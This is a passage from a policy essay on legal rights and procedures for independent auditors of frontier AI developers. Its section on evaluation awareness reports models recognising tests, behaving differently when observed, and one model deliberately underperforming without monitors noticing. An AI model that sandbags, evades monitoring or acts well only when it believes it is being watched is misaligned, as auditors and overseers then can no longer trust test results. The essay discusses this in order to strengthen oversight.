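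Developers also worry that evaluators will remember confidential information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic feared embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. According to an unnamed source, the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If adopted, the ban evidently did not cover whole organisations, since METR later had agreements with both companies.

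Another source told Reuters that what a lab considers vital intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. For example, a new training method might be both a commercial secret and the reason a model behaves dangerously. If everything commercially sensitive were exempt, the developer could withhold that method from the evaluator.

The findings themselves can be hazardous. A full record of a biology test might name specific pathogens and describe how the tester got past the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting such records to evaluators with strong security, and removing details that the conclusions don't depend on.

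### Testing without taking a copy

An auditor can work on the developer's premises, as the Hugging Face team did when it read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues point to mergers, in which buyers often examine a target company's secrets in a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space. The "clean team" that sees these secrets stays out of decisions in which it could misuse them. The developer can also issue monitored laptops, set accounts to expire automatically and log every file the auditor opens.

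The auditor also has to keep her test questions secret, because the developer could otherwise train the model to pass the tests. A financial auditor has a milder version of this problem when she chooses which invoices to check. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that also prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

Privacy-enhancing technologies are meant to protect both sides of an audit. The non-profit OpenMined has built a system in which a researcher writes code to answer a question, the owner of the data or model approves the code, and the researcher receives only the answer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two pilots.

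In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to practise on. The researchers submitted code to test whether the platform promoted sexually suggestive videos disproportionately. Dailymotion let the code run, and the researchers found that the platform did not. Because they never saw the underlying data, neither side had to go through an extensive legal review.

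Anthropic and the UK's AISI ran an evaluation in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can certify which code has run inside it. Anthropic supplied the model and AISI supplied the biology questions. The design kept the model's weights hidden from AISI and the questions hidden from Anthropic, although Anthropic could see the code that fed the questions to the model. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

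That pilot used GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019 and which can run on a laptop, and the questions were also public. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of tests only on small systems that were not in commercial use, and Charnock and colleagues noted that an enclave still needed all the parties online at once. Beers and Toner therefore seem premature in arguing that the basic research problems are solved and that owners can no longer use security or secrecy as a conclusive excuse.

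Approving each piece of code works better for a fixed list of questions than for an investigation, where the next question depends on the last answer. The enclave's certificate also doesn't prove that the model inside is the one customers use. Beers and Toner mention a check for swapped models only as a possible future feature.

In both pilots, the owner could refuse any question. Technology can weaken a developer's reasons for refusing but cannot force the developer to agree, so Beers and Toner want legislation to require cooperation with important research.

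### When a security protocol becomes a refusal

Investigators at OpenAI had more than 70,000 messages and files to review. At one minute each, three people would have needed about 49 eight-hour days to read them. The investigators had six days on the premises, so they used AI agents to search and sort the material. If OpenAI had banned analysis software on security grounds, the investigators could still have opened any message, but they would not have had time to review them all.

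A protocol amounts to a refusal if it stops an auditor from running a necessary test and the developer offers no other way to do it. SB 315 requires only that a protocol serve a listed purpose, so a ban on analysis software could pass. The FRONTIER Act bill's "narrowly tailored" wording for verification organisations is better, but it focuses on whether the protocol restricts more than it needs to protect the developer's secret, and a court might never consider whether the audit could still work.

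| Protocol | Reasonable version | Version that amounts to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **No copying of weights** | The auditor runs her tests on the developer's servers | She may use only the public chatbot, although she needs to test the model's internals |
| **Limit on queries** | The limit is above what her test requires | 100 a day for 20 days, when she needs 3,000 |
| **No notes** | She may not write down weapon instructions | She may not write down dates or test results |
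| **Approval of code** | The developer checks quickly for attempts to steal data | The developer may reject a question without giving a reason |
| **Observer from the developer** | The observer watches for copying | The observer sees secret test questions or sits in on confidential interviews |
| **No work for rivals** | The ban covers one person for a short time | The ban covers her whole organisation for years |

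A statute could tell these apart with a short procedure:

1. The developer says in writing what each protocol protects and what harm it prevents.
2. If a protocol blocks a test or makes it unreliable, the auditor names the test and explains why the audit needs it.
3. The developer has five working days to remove the obstacle or offer another method, and must show that the method would answer the same question as reliably and in time.
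4. If they still disagree, an independent reviewer with security expertise decides within another five working days.
5. If the developer then keeps a protocol that the reviewer has rejected, the law treats this as a refusal of access, with the same penalty.

Brundage and colleagues also want independent mediation to settle disputes over access quickly. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests that a similar reviewer decide which dangerous details to withhold from publication. The published report would still record the evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement. One body could do both jobs, because both require judging whether a claim about security is genuine.

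The developer should have to prove that its alternative works, since it knows its own systems and the auditor may never have seen them. An auditor who demanded dozens of marginal tests could make this burdensome, so the second step requires the auditor to link each test to the audit's purpose. The reviewer could also use experiments like those of Goyal and colleagues. If the developer offered extra queries in place of activations, the reviewer could ask whether extra queries had ever made up for missing activations in that type of audit.

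Some disputes will involve a real danger and no good alternative. For example, an auditor with weak security may want to keep the records of a biological weapons test on her own computers. The developer should be able to insist that she work on its premises, or that a better-protected auditor do that part of the work, but it should not be able to cancel the test. If neither arrangement is safe, the auditor should report what she could not examine.

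Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor draw an adverse inference, meaning she assumes the missing evidence is unfavourable. They cite the auditing standards ISA 705 and AS 3105, but neither includes such a presumption. An adverse inference seems fair against a developer that has ignored the reviewer's decision, but it would be unfair to one that had shown it could not run the test safely.

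## Why fault, timing and audit standards do not carry over cleanly

Company law punishes officers who knowingly or recklessly give an auditor false information. But if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, an executive may report the misleading result with no idea that anything is wrong. This can happen even if the auditor can run every test she needs.

Company audits also differ from audits of frontier models in three other ways. They cover a closed period, apply accepted accounting rules and examine businesses that the company controls, whereas frontier models change between audits, no accepted rules define a safe model, and outsiders may run copies. Lawmakers can partly address each difference, but each remedy has drawbacks.

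### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Developers report it in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), developers typically measure it for these cards by using an AI judge to find places where a model's reasoning text mentions that it may be in a test. This method misses a model that recognises the test but doesn't mention it.

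Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reproduces findings from the UK's AISI on how often the model mentions that it might be in a test and how well it can tell real data from synthetic data. When AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research agent, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs. AISI attributes this low rate mainly to new methods for making its tests realistic. AISI also showed the model pairs of real deployment data and synthetic copies and asked it to identify which was real. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, 72% for the older Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. The model may not use this ability unless asked, but an auditor can't assume that it believed a test was real just because it didn't mention the possibility of a test.

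The rate of verbalised awareness also varies between models. Anthropic found significantly more in Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models, and less in Opus 5, but did not know why the rate fell. For Mythos 5, Anthropic described the rates as significant and the awareness as "not always verbalized".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results, and says that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor and puts less incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it.

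It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, with limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases behaved worse after Anthropic steered it away from thoughts of being tested. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers.

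The auditor's identity may also affect how a model answers. As Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. An auditor should therefore be able to run some tests from accounts that look like a customer's.

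A model's awareness of being tested can undermine an audit even if no one at the developer lies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

### What an honest officer should have to do

Suppose a head of safety tells an auditor that a model attempted sabotage in none of 2,000 tests. This is true, but the model detected the tests and sometimes attempts sabotage in real use. She would not be guilty of an offence modelled on section 501 of the Companies Act, because she neither knew of the problem nor consciously took an unreasonable risk of misleading the auditor.

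The developers' own publications weaken this defence. An executive can hardly claim she never considered that a test might mislead if her company has written that evaluation awareness limits its results. But she may not have known that this particular test did, and a court could find it reasonable to rely on the best test available. Illinois's SB 315 similarly excuses a developer's false public statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Because both conditions must be met, a sincere statement could still bring a penalty if the company had ignored its own researchers' warnings.

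Lawmakers could make officers liable for any false result, whatever they knew. That would punish people for behaviour they had no means of discovering, and sensible executives would respond by telling auditors as little as possible. It would be better to regulate what officers can control:

- **A duty to investigate.** Before relying on a test, the developer would have to check whether the model recognised it and whether that affected the result.
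- **A duty to preserve records.** The developer would keep the prompts, the full reasoning text, the discarded runs and the exact version of the model, so that a later auditor could repeat the test with better methods.
- **A duty to disclose doubts.** Along with each result, the auditor would receive any evidence the developer had that the result might be wrong, including objections from its own staff.

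Developers can now partly do what the duty to investigate requires. In June 2026, the South Korean technology site Digital Today reported on an OpenAI method called Deployment Simulation. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 recognised the company's existing tests as tests 99.72% of the time. Under the simulation the rate was 5.12%, close to the 5.38% at which the model mistook real users' messages for tests. A developer that still relied only on the older kind of test would now struggle to claim it had investigated properly.

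Realistic tests may depend on real users' data, which raises privacy problems, and ordinary use seldom includes the rare situations that worry auditors most. In Krywko's article, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce says that sampling random interactions doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems.

Record-keeping is easier to require, but SB 315 requires little of it. A developer must keep its audit reports, but the Act has no general rule about raw test records. Germer's warning that oversight starts too late without records made at the time is especially relevant here, because nobody can recheck a test for awareness if only the score survives. The main drawback is that an archive of old models, some without safeguards, would attract thieves, so the law should let developers store them encrypted and offline.

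The duty to disclose doubts is probably the most valuable of the three, and the easiest to evade. A company could attach the same two pages of caveats to every result. The law should require specifics, such as the measured rate of awareness and the name of any internal memo that disputed the conclusion. If the head of safety withheld such a memo, prosecutors would have a case against her for her own conduct. If she disclosed it, she would be safe from prosecution even if the model later caused harm.

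Requiring disclosure to the auditor would also fill a gap in the Illinois incident rules. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it does so in an evaluation designed to provoke the deception. This exception is sensible, but the auditor may not learn of the deception unless someone is required to disclose it.

### What changes between annual audits

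A company's accounts describe a year that has ended. The auditor may sign them three months later, but the sales they record will not have changed. SB 315 adopts the same annual schedule, requiring a large developer to retain an auditor every year from 2028. It does not specify which period the audit must cover or how soon the auditor must finish.

Suppose an auditor finishes an audit at the end of March 2028. The developer's staff start using a new model in early May, and the company releases it in early August. If the next audit ends in late March 2029, the first independent finding on that model will come almost eleven months after staff began using it and nearly eight months after its release, by which time the developer may have replaced it.

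Safeguards can change just as quickly. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back a large training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. An auditor's report on the controls in June would have been out of date by September. OpenAI also applied new safeguards to internal use of Astra, including tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. An audit that started at release would miss the earlier internal use that those tests were meant to protect.

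System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September and logged six changes to it on three dates that month, including corrections to health scores from a misconfigured test. According to the card, its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Opus 5. None of this is improper, but an auditor has to know which version each number describes.

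Company law partly addresses this by requiring American listed companies to report certain events, such as the departure of their auditor, within four business days instead of waiting for the annual report. SB 315 similarly requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. But all of the SB 315 reports come from the developer, and no auditor has to check them when they appear.

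Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for anything that can change overnight. Every conclusion would state the model version and safeguards it assumed, and would lapse if either changed materially. They point to aviation, where a company that no longer meets the requirements has to seek a change to its certificate.

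| | Annual audit | Review after an event | Continuous assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suits** | Governance, staffing, record-keeping | New models, first internal use, serious incidents | Safeguard settings, model behaviour, access logs |
| **Main weakness** | Out of date within months | Depends on how the law defines the event | Expensive, and auditors may grow too close to staff |
| **What the developer can exploit** | The gap between audits | Several small changes in place of one large one | Friendly relations with the auditor |

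Defining an event is the hard part. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review. SB 315 largely leaves the question to the developer, which must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. A better rule would name the triggers: first internal use with access to real systems, first release, removal of a safeguard, and a serious incident. It would also count small changes since the last review together, so that ten minor updates could amount to a major one.

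Requiring a review before each change to a safeguard would sometimes delay useful repairs, and a developer might leave a known flaw in place for weeks. Urgent fixes should therefore go ahead at once, and the auditor should review them afterwards.

Continuous assessment would leave fewer gaps, but it puts auditors in the company's office every day. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go to staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating auditors would help, but it wastes what they have learned, and there are few qualified auditors.

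An annual audit, plus reviews at the named events, is probably the best minimum for now. Automated monitoring can inform both, but few legislators could write a sensible statutory standard for it yet.

### Which standards exist

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published accounting rules and can ignore errors that are not material. Under international auditing standards, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, or about £10 million for a company with a pre-tax profit of £200 million. They then lower it for matters such as fraud, where even a small sum can be important.

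AI auditors had several standards by late 2026, but none that does the same job.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001 (2023)** | How an organisation manages AI, including its policies, roles and risk assessments | How dangerous a model may be |
| **NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023)** | Voluntary American guidance on finding and managing risks | Any pass mark |
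| **EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025)** | How developers assess and reduce systemic risks | Common limits, since each developer sets its own |
| **AEF-1** | Evaluators' access, independence and conflicts of interest | Which results are acceptable |
| **Developer's own safety framework** | The tests and safeguards the developer has promised | Whether those promises are good enough |

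ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is the closest to a professional standard for frontier evaluators. It forbids payment that depends on results and, according to Brundage and colleagues, lets evaluators choose their methods. Two evaluators could both follow it and still disagree about whether a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that there was no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for frontier audits, and Krywko found much the same in September.

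SB 315 doesn't specify whose "generally accepted auditing standards" an audit must follow. An Illinois auditor could use accountants' general standards for checking things other than accounts, the best known of which is ISAE 3000. But ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria before the work starts, meaning criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. It would be hard to treat a framework that promises "appropriate safeguards" as meeting that requirement. Under the Act, an audit must also address whether a developer has "substantially complied" and what its "material deviations" were, but the Act defines neither phrase.

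This vagueness is partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* explains that California's SB 53, which inspired the Illinois law, lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, and lets government verify their claims. This approach avoids locking immature methods into law, but it also lets a developer make its audit easier by promising less.

Lawmakers cannot simply borrow a percentage threshold from accounting. Suppose a model gives usable weapon instructions in 2 of 1,000 attempts. An error of 0.2% would be too small to matter in a set of accounts, but if people made 50,000 such attempts in a year, the model would help 100 times. In accounts, an overstatement in one place can also cancel an understatement in another, whereas the model's 998 refusals do not offset the two sets of instructions it gave.

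### Whether withholding can be a crime without a standard

A person should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. An executive could fairly complain if she were imprisoned for failing to hand over "relevant" safety information when experts disagree about what is relevant. British directors must make sure that the auditor has all relevant information, and that duty works because directors and auditors know roughly what an opinion on accounts requires.

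This objection has little force once the auditor has asked for something specific. If the auditor requests the logs of every virology test run since March, the executive knows what to provide. The executive doesn't need a theory of AI safety to recognise a refusal, or to know that denying the logs exist would be a lie. It is therefore fair today to make misleading the auditor an offence and to penalise ignoring a valid request. The law would still need a quick way to settle whether a request was within the audit's scope.

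Failing to volunteer information is different. Here the law could list what every developer must disclose unasked:

1. every model in use, including those that only staff can use;
2. every failed test for a danger named in the developer's own framework;
3. any change to the model or its safeguards after a test;
4. evidence that the model recognised the test.

An executive can check a list like this, but lists become outdated. A developer might rename a failed test an "exploratory exercise", or discover a danger that nobody thought to include. A general duty could cover what the list misses, using a materiality test with no numerical threshold. In American securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In an AI version, a fact could be material if a reasonable auditor would have considered it important to her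 conclusion.

Breach of the general duty should lead to a civil penalty for the company. It could be a crime for individuals only if they knew the information mattered and hid it for that reason. American courts accept that requiring guilty knowledge can make a vague law less unfair, and there would be little doubt that anyone who emailed "make sure the auditors never see this" had notice. The drawback is that some careless executives would escape prosecution until the standards improve.

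### Financial auditing also began without standards

Supporters of early legislation can rightly reply that Parliament gave auditors legal rights before accounting standards existed, and that the legal duties helped bring those standards about.

The British record mostly supports them. The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 required companies to appoint auditors and let them inspect the books and call on the company's staff for help. It required a "full and fair" balance sheet but did not define the phrase, and auditors needed no qualification. Parliament abandoned compulsory audits for most companies in 1856, then restored them in 1900 and gave auditors the right to see the books and get explanations from directors and officers. The accounting profession published its first formal standard only in 1971.

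Court rulings and scandals shaped what auditors had to check. In the *Kingston Cotton Mill* case of 1896, the Court of Appeal held that auditors could trust a manager's inventory figures unless something made them suspicious. American auditors still worked in much the same way in 1938, when a scandal broke at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. About $19 million of its $87 million in assets did not exist, including inventory in imaginary Canadian warehouses. Since 1933, federal law had required companies selling securities to the public to provide audited accounts. The auditors had followed normal practice, which didn't include inspecting the inventory. In 1939 the American accountants' institute made it standard procedure to observe inventory counts and to write to customers to confirm what they owed.

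So the law can come before the standards. But the first British attempt lasted twelve years, and the standards took generations to develop. Victorian auditors also had an advantage that AI auditors lack, because merchants had kept double-entry books for centuries and broadly agreed on what a ledger was. And if the AI equivalent of the McKesson scandal is an epidemic, learning from scandals is a terrible way to develop standards. But that danger is also a reason not to wait for perfect standards before giving auditors access.

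For an AI law, the order in which Britain added its audit rules seems a more useful model than the pace. Auditors had a right to information long before they had detailed standards. Prosecutors could charge directors who published false accounts, but Parliament did not create the specific offence of misleading an auditor until 1976, five years after the first accounting standard. An AI law need not wait as long to add such rules, especially a ban on plainly lying to auditors. It could give auditors access now, require them to record which criteria they used and where these failed, and let a public body use that experience to write standards. Brundage and colleagues want such a body, modelled on the PCAOB, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The risk is that the first few auditors' habits become the rules because there is no other practice to draw on.

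### Foreign developers and their affiliates

Access rights also assume that a court can reach whoever has the evidence. American state laws reach widely in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have effectively set a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all three states. From 2027, SB 315 will bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. But the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

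A corporate group can make the audit duty harder to enforce. Suppose a company in Singapore trains a model and its American sister company sells it in Chicago. SB 315 adds their revenues together, but it defines a frontier developer as the person who trains the model, so the duty to hire an auditor seems to fall on the company in Singapore. The state attorney general has one good argument against this, which is that the Act's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert and so might cover both companies. Otherwise, nothing in the Act expressly requires an affiliate to answer the auditor's questions.

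Section 500 of the UK Companies Act applies only from a parent company down to its foreign subsidiaries, so a similar rule would help only if the American company owned the one in Singapore. This limit is workable for financial auditors because they report on the parent's accounts and need information from the companies it owns. With AI, the company within the law's jurisdiction is often only a sales office, and a similar rule would not extend from there up to its parent.

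The best solution is to put the duty on any company that offers the model in the jurisdiction, and to let it do so only if its whole corporate group cooperates. The EU AI Act does part of this. It applies to developers that put models on the EU market wherever they are based, and it requires most of those outside the EU to appoint a representative there who keeps the technical documents available for the AI Office. Anthropic names an Irish company as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area. If the group refuses to cooperate, the penalty should be loss of access to the market, not punishment of local managers. A manager in Dublin may know little about a training run in San Francisco, and it would be unfair to punish her for her superiors' refusal.

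The United States has used the threat of losing market access to secure inspections of financial auditors. For years, Chinese authorities kept the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board could not inspect. In December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. China gave way because the companies wanted access to American investors. An AI developer with few customers in the country threatening a ban would have less reason to comply, and the ban would also hurt local businesses that had built products on the developer's model.

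### Contractors and open weights

Contractors pose a similar problem because SB 315 requires the auditor to assess how they carry out the developer's safety duties, but its access clause doesn't expressly bind them.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that relies on an outside technology company for a critical function must have a contract that gives the bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator the right to inspect that company. An AI law could require developers to put a similar clause in their contracts with suppliers and extend it to subcontractors. Large cloud companies would insist on protecting their other customers' data, and some small contractors might turn the work away. Contracts signed before the law took effect would lack the clause, so developers would need time to renegotiate them.

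Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it on private computers. The developer cannot tell an auditor what has become of those copies, and an order to suspend the model would not stop them from running. The auditor can run white-box tests without asking permission, but she still cannot see the training records or the discarded tests, and a foreign developer may ignore her questions.

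Responsibility for altered copies is also uncertain. SB 315 counts the computing power used in both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a small firm that adapts a very large open model might technically count as a frontier developer, though it would face the audit only if it also passed the revenue threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, so someone who does only that would generally not count as the new provider.

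The useful time to audit an open-weight model is before release, because the developer cannot recall copies afterwards. The auditor should test the model with the kinds of changes an attacker would make, and should see the developer's own test results while the developer can still change its plans. Pre-release audits would delay open developers more than closed ones, which can fix some faults after launch, and developers outside the law's reach could release first. Lawmakers could also put duties on large companies that host open models for local customers. A host could let an auditor test the copy it runs and check its safeguards, but it could not explain how someone else trained the model.
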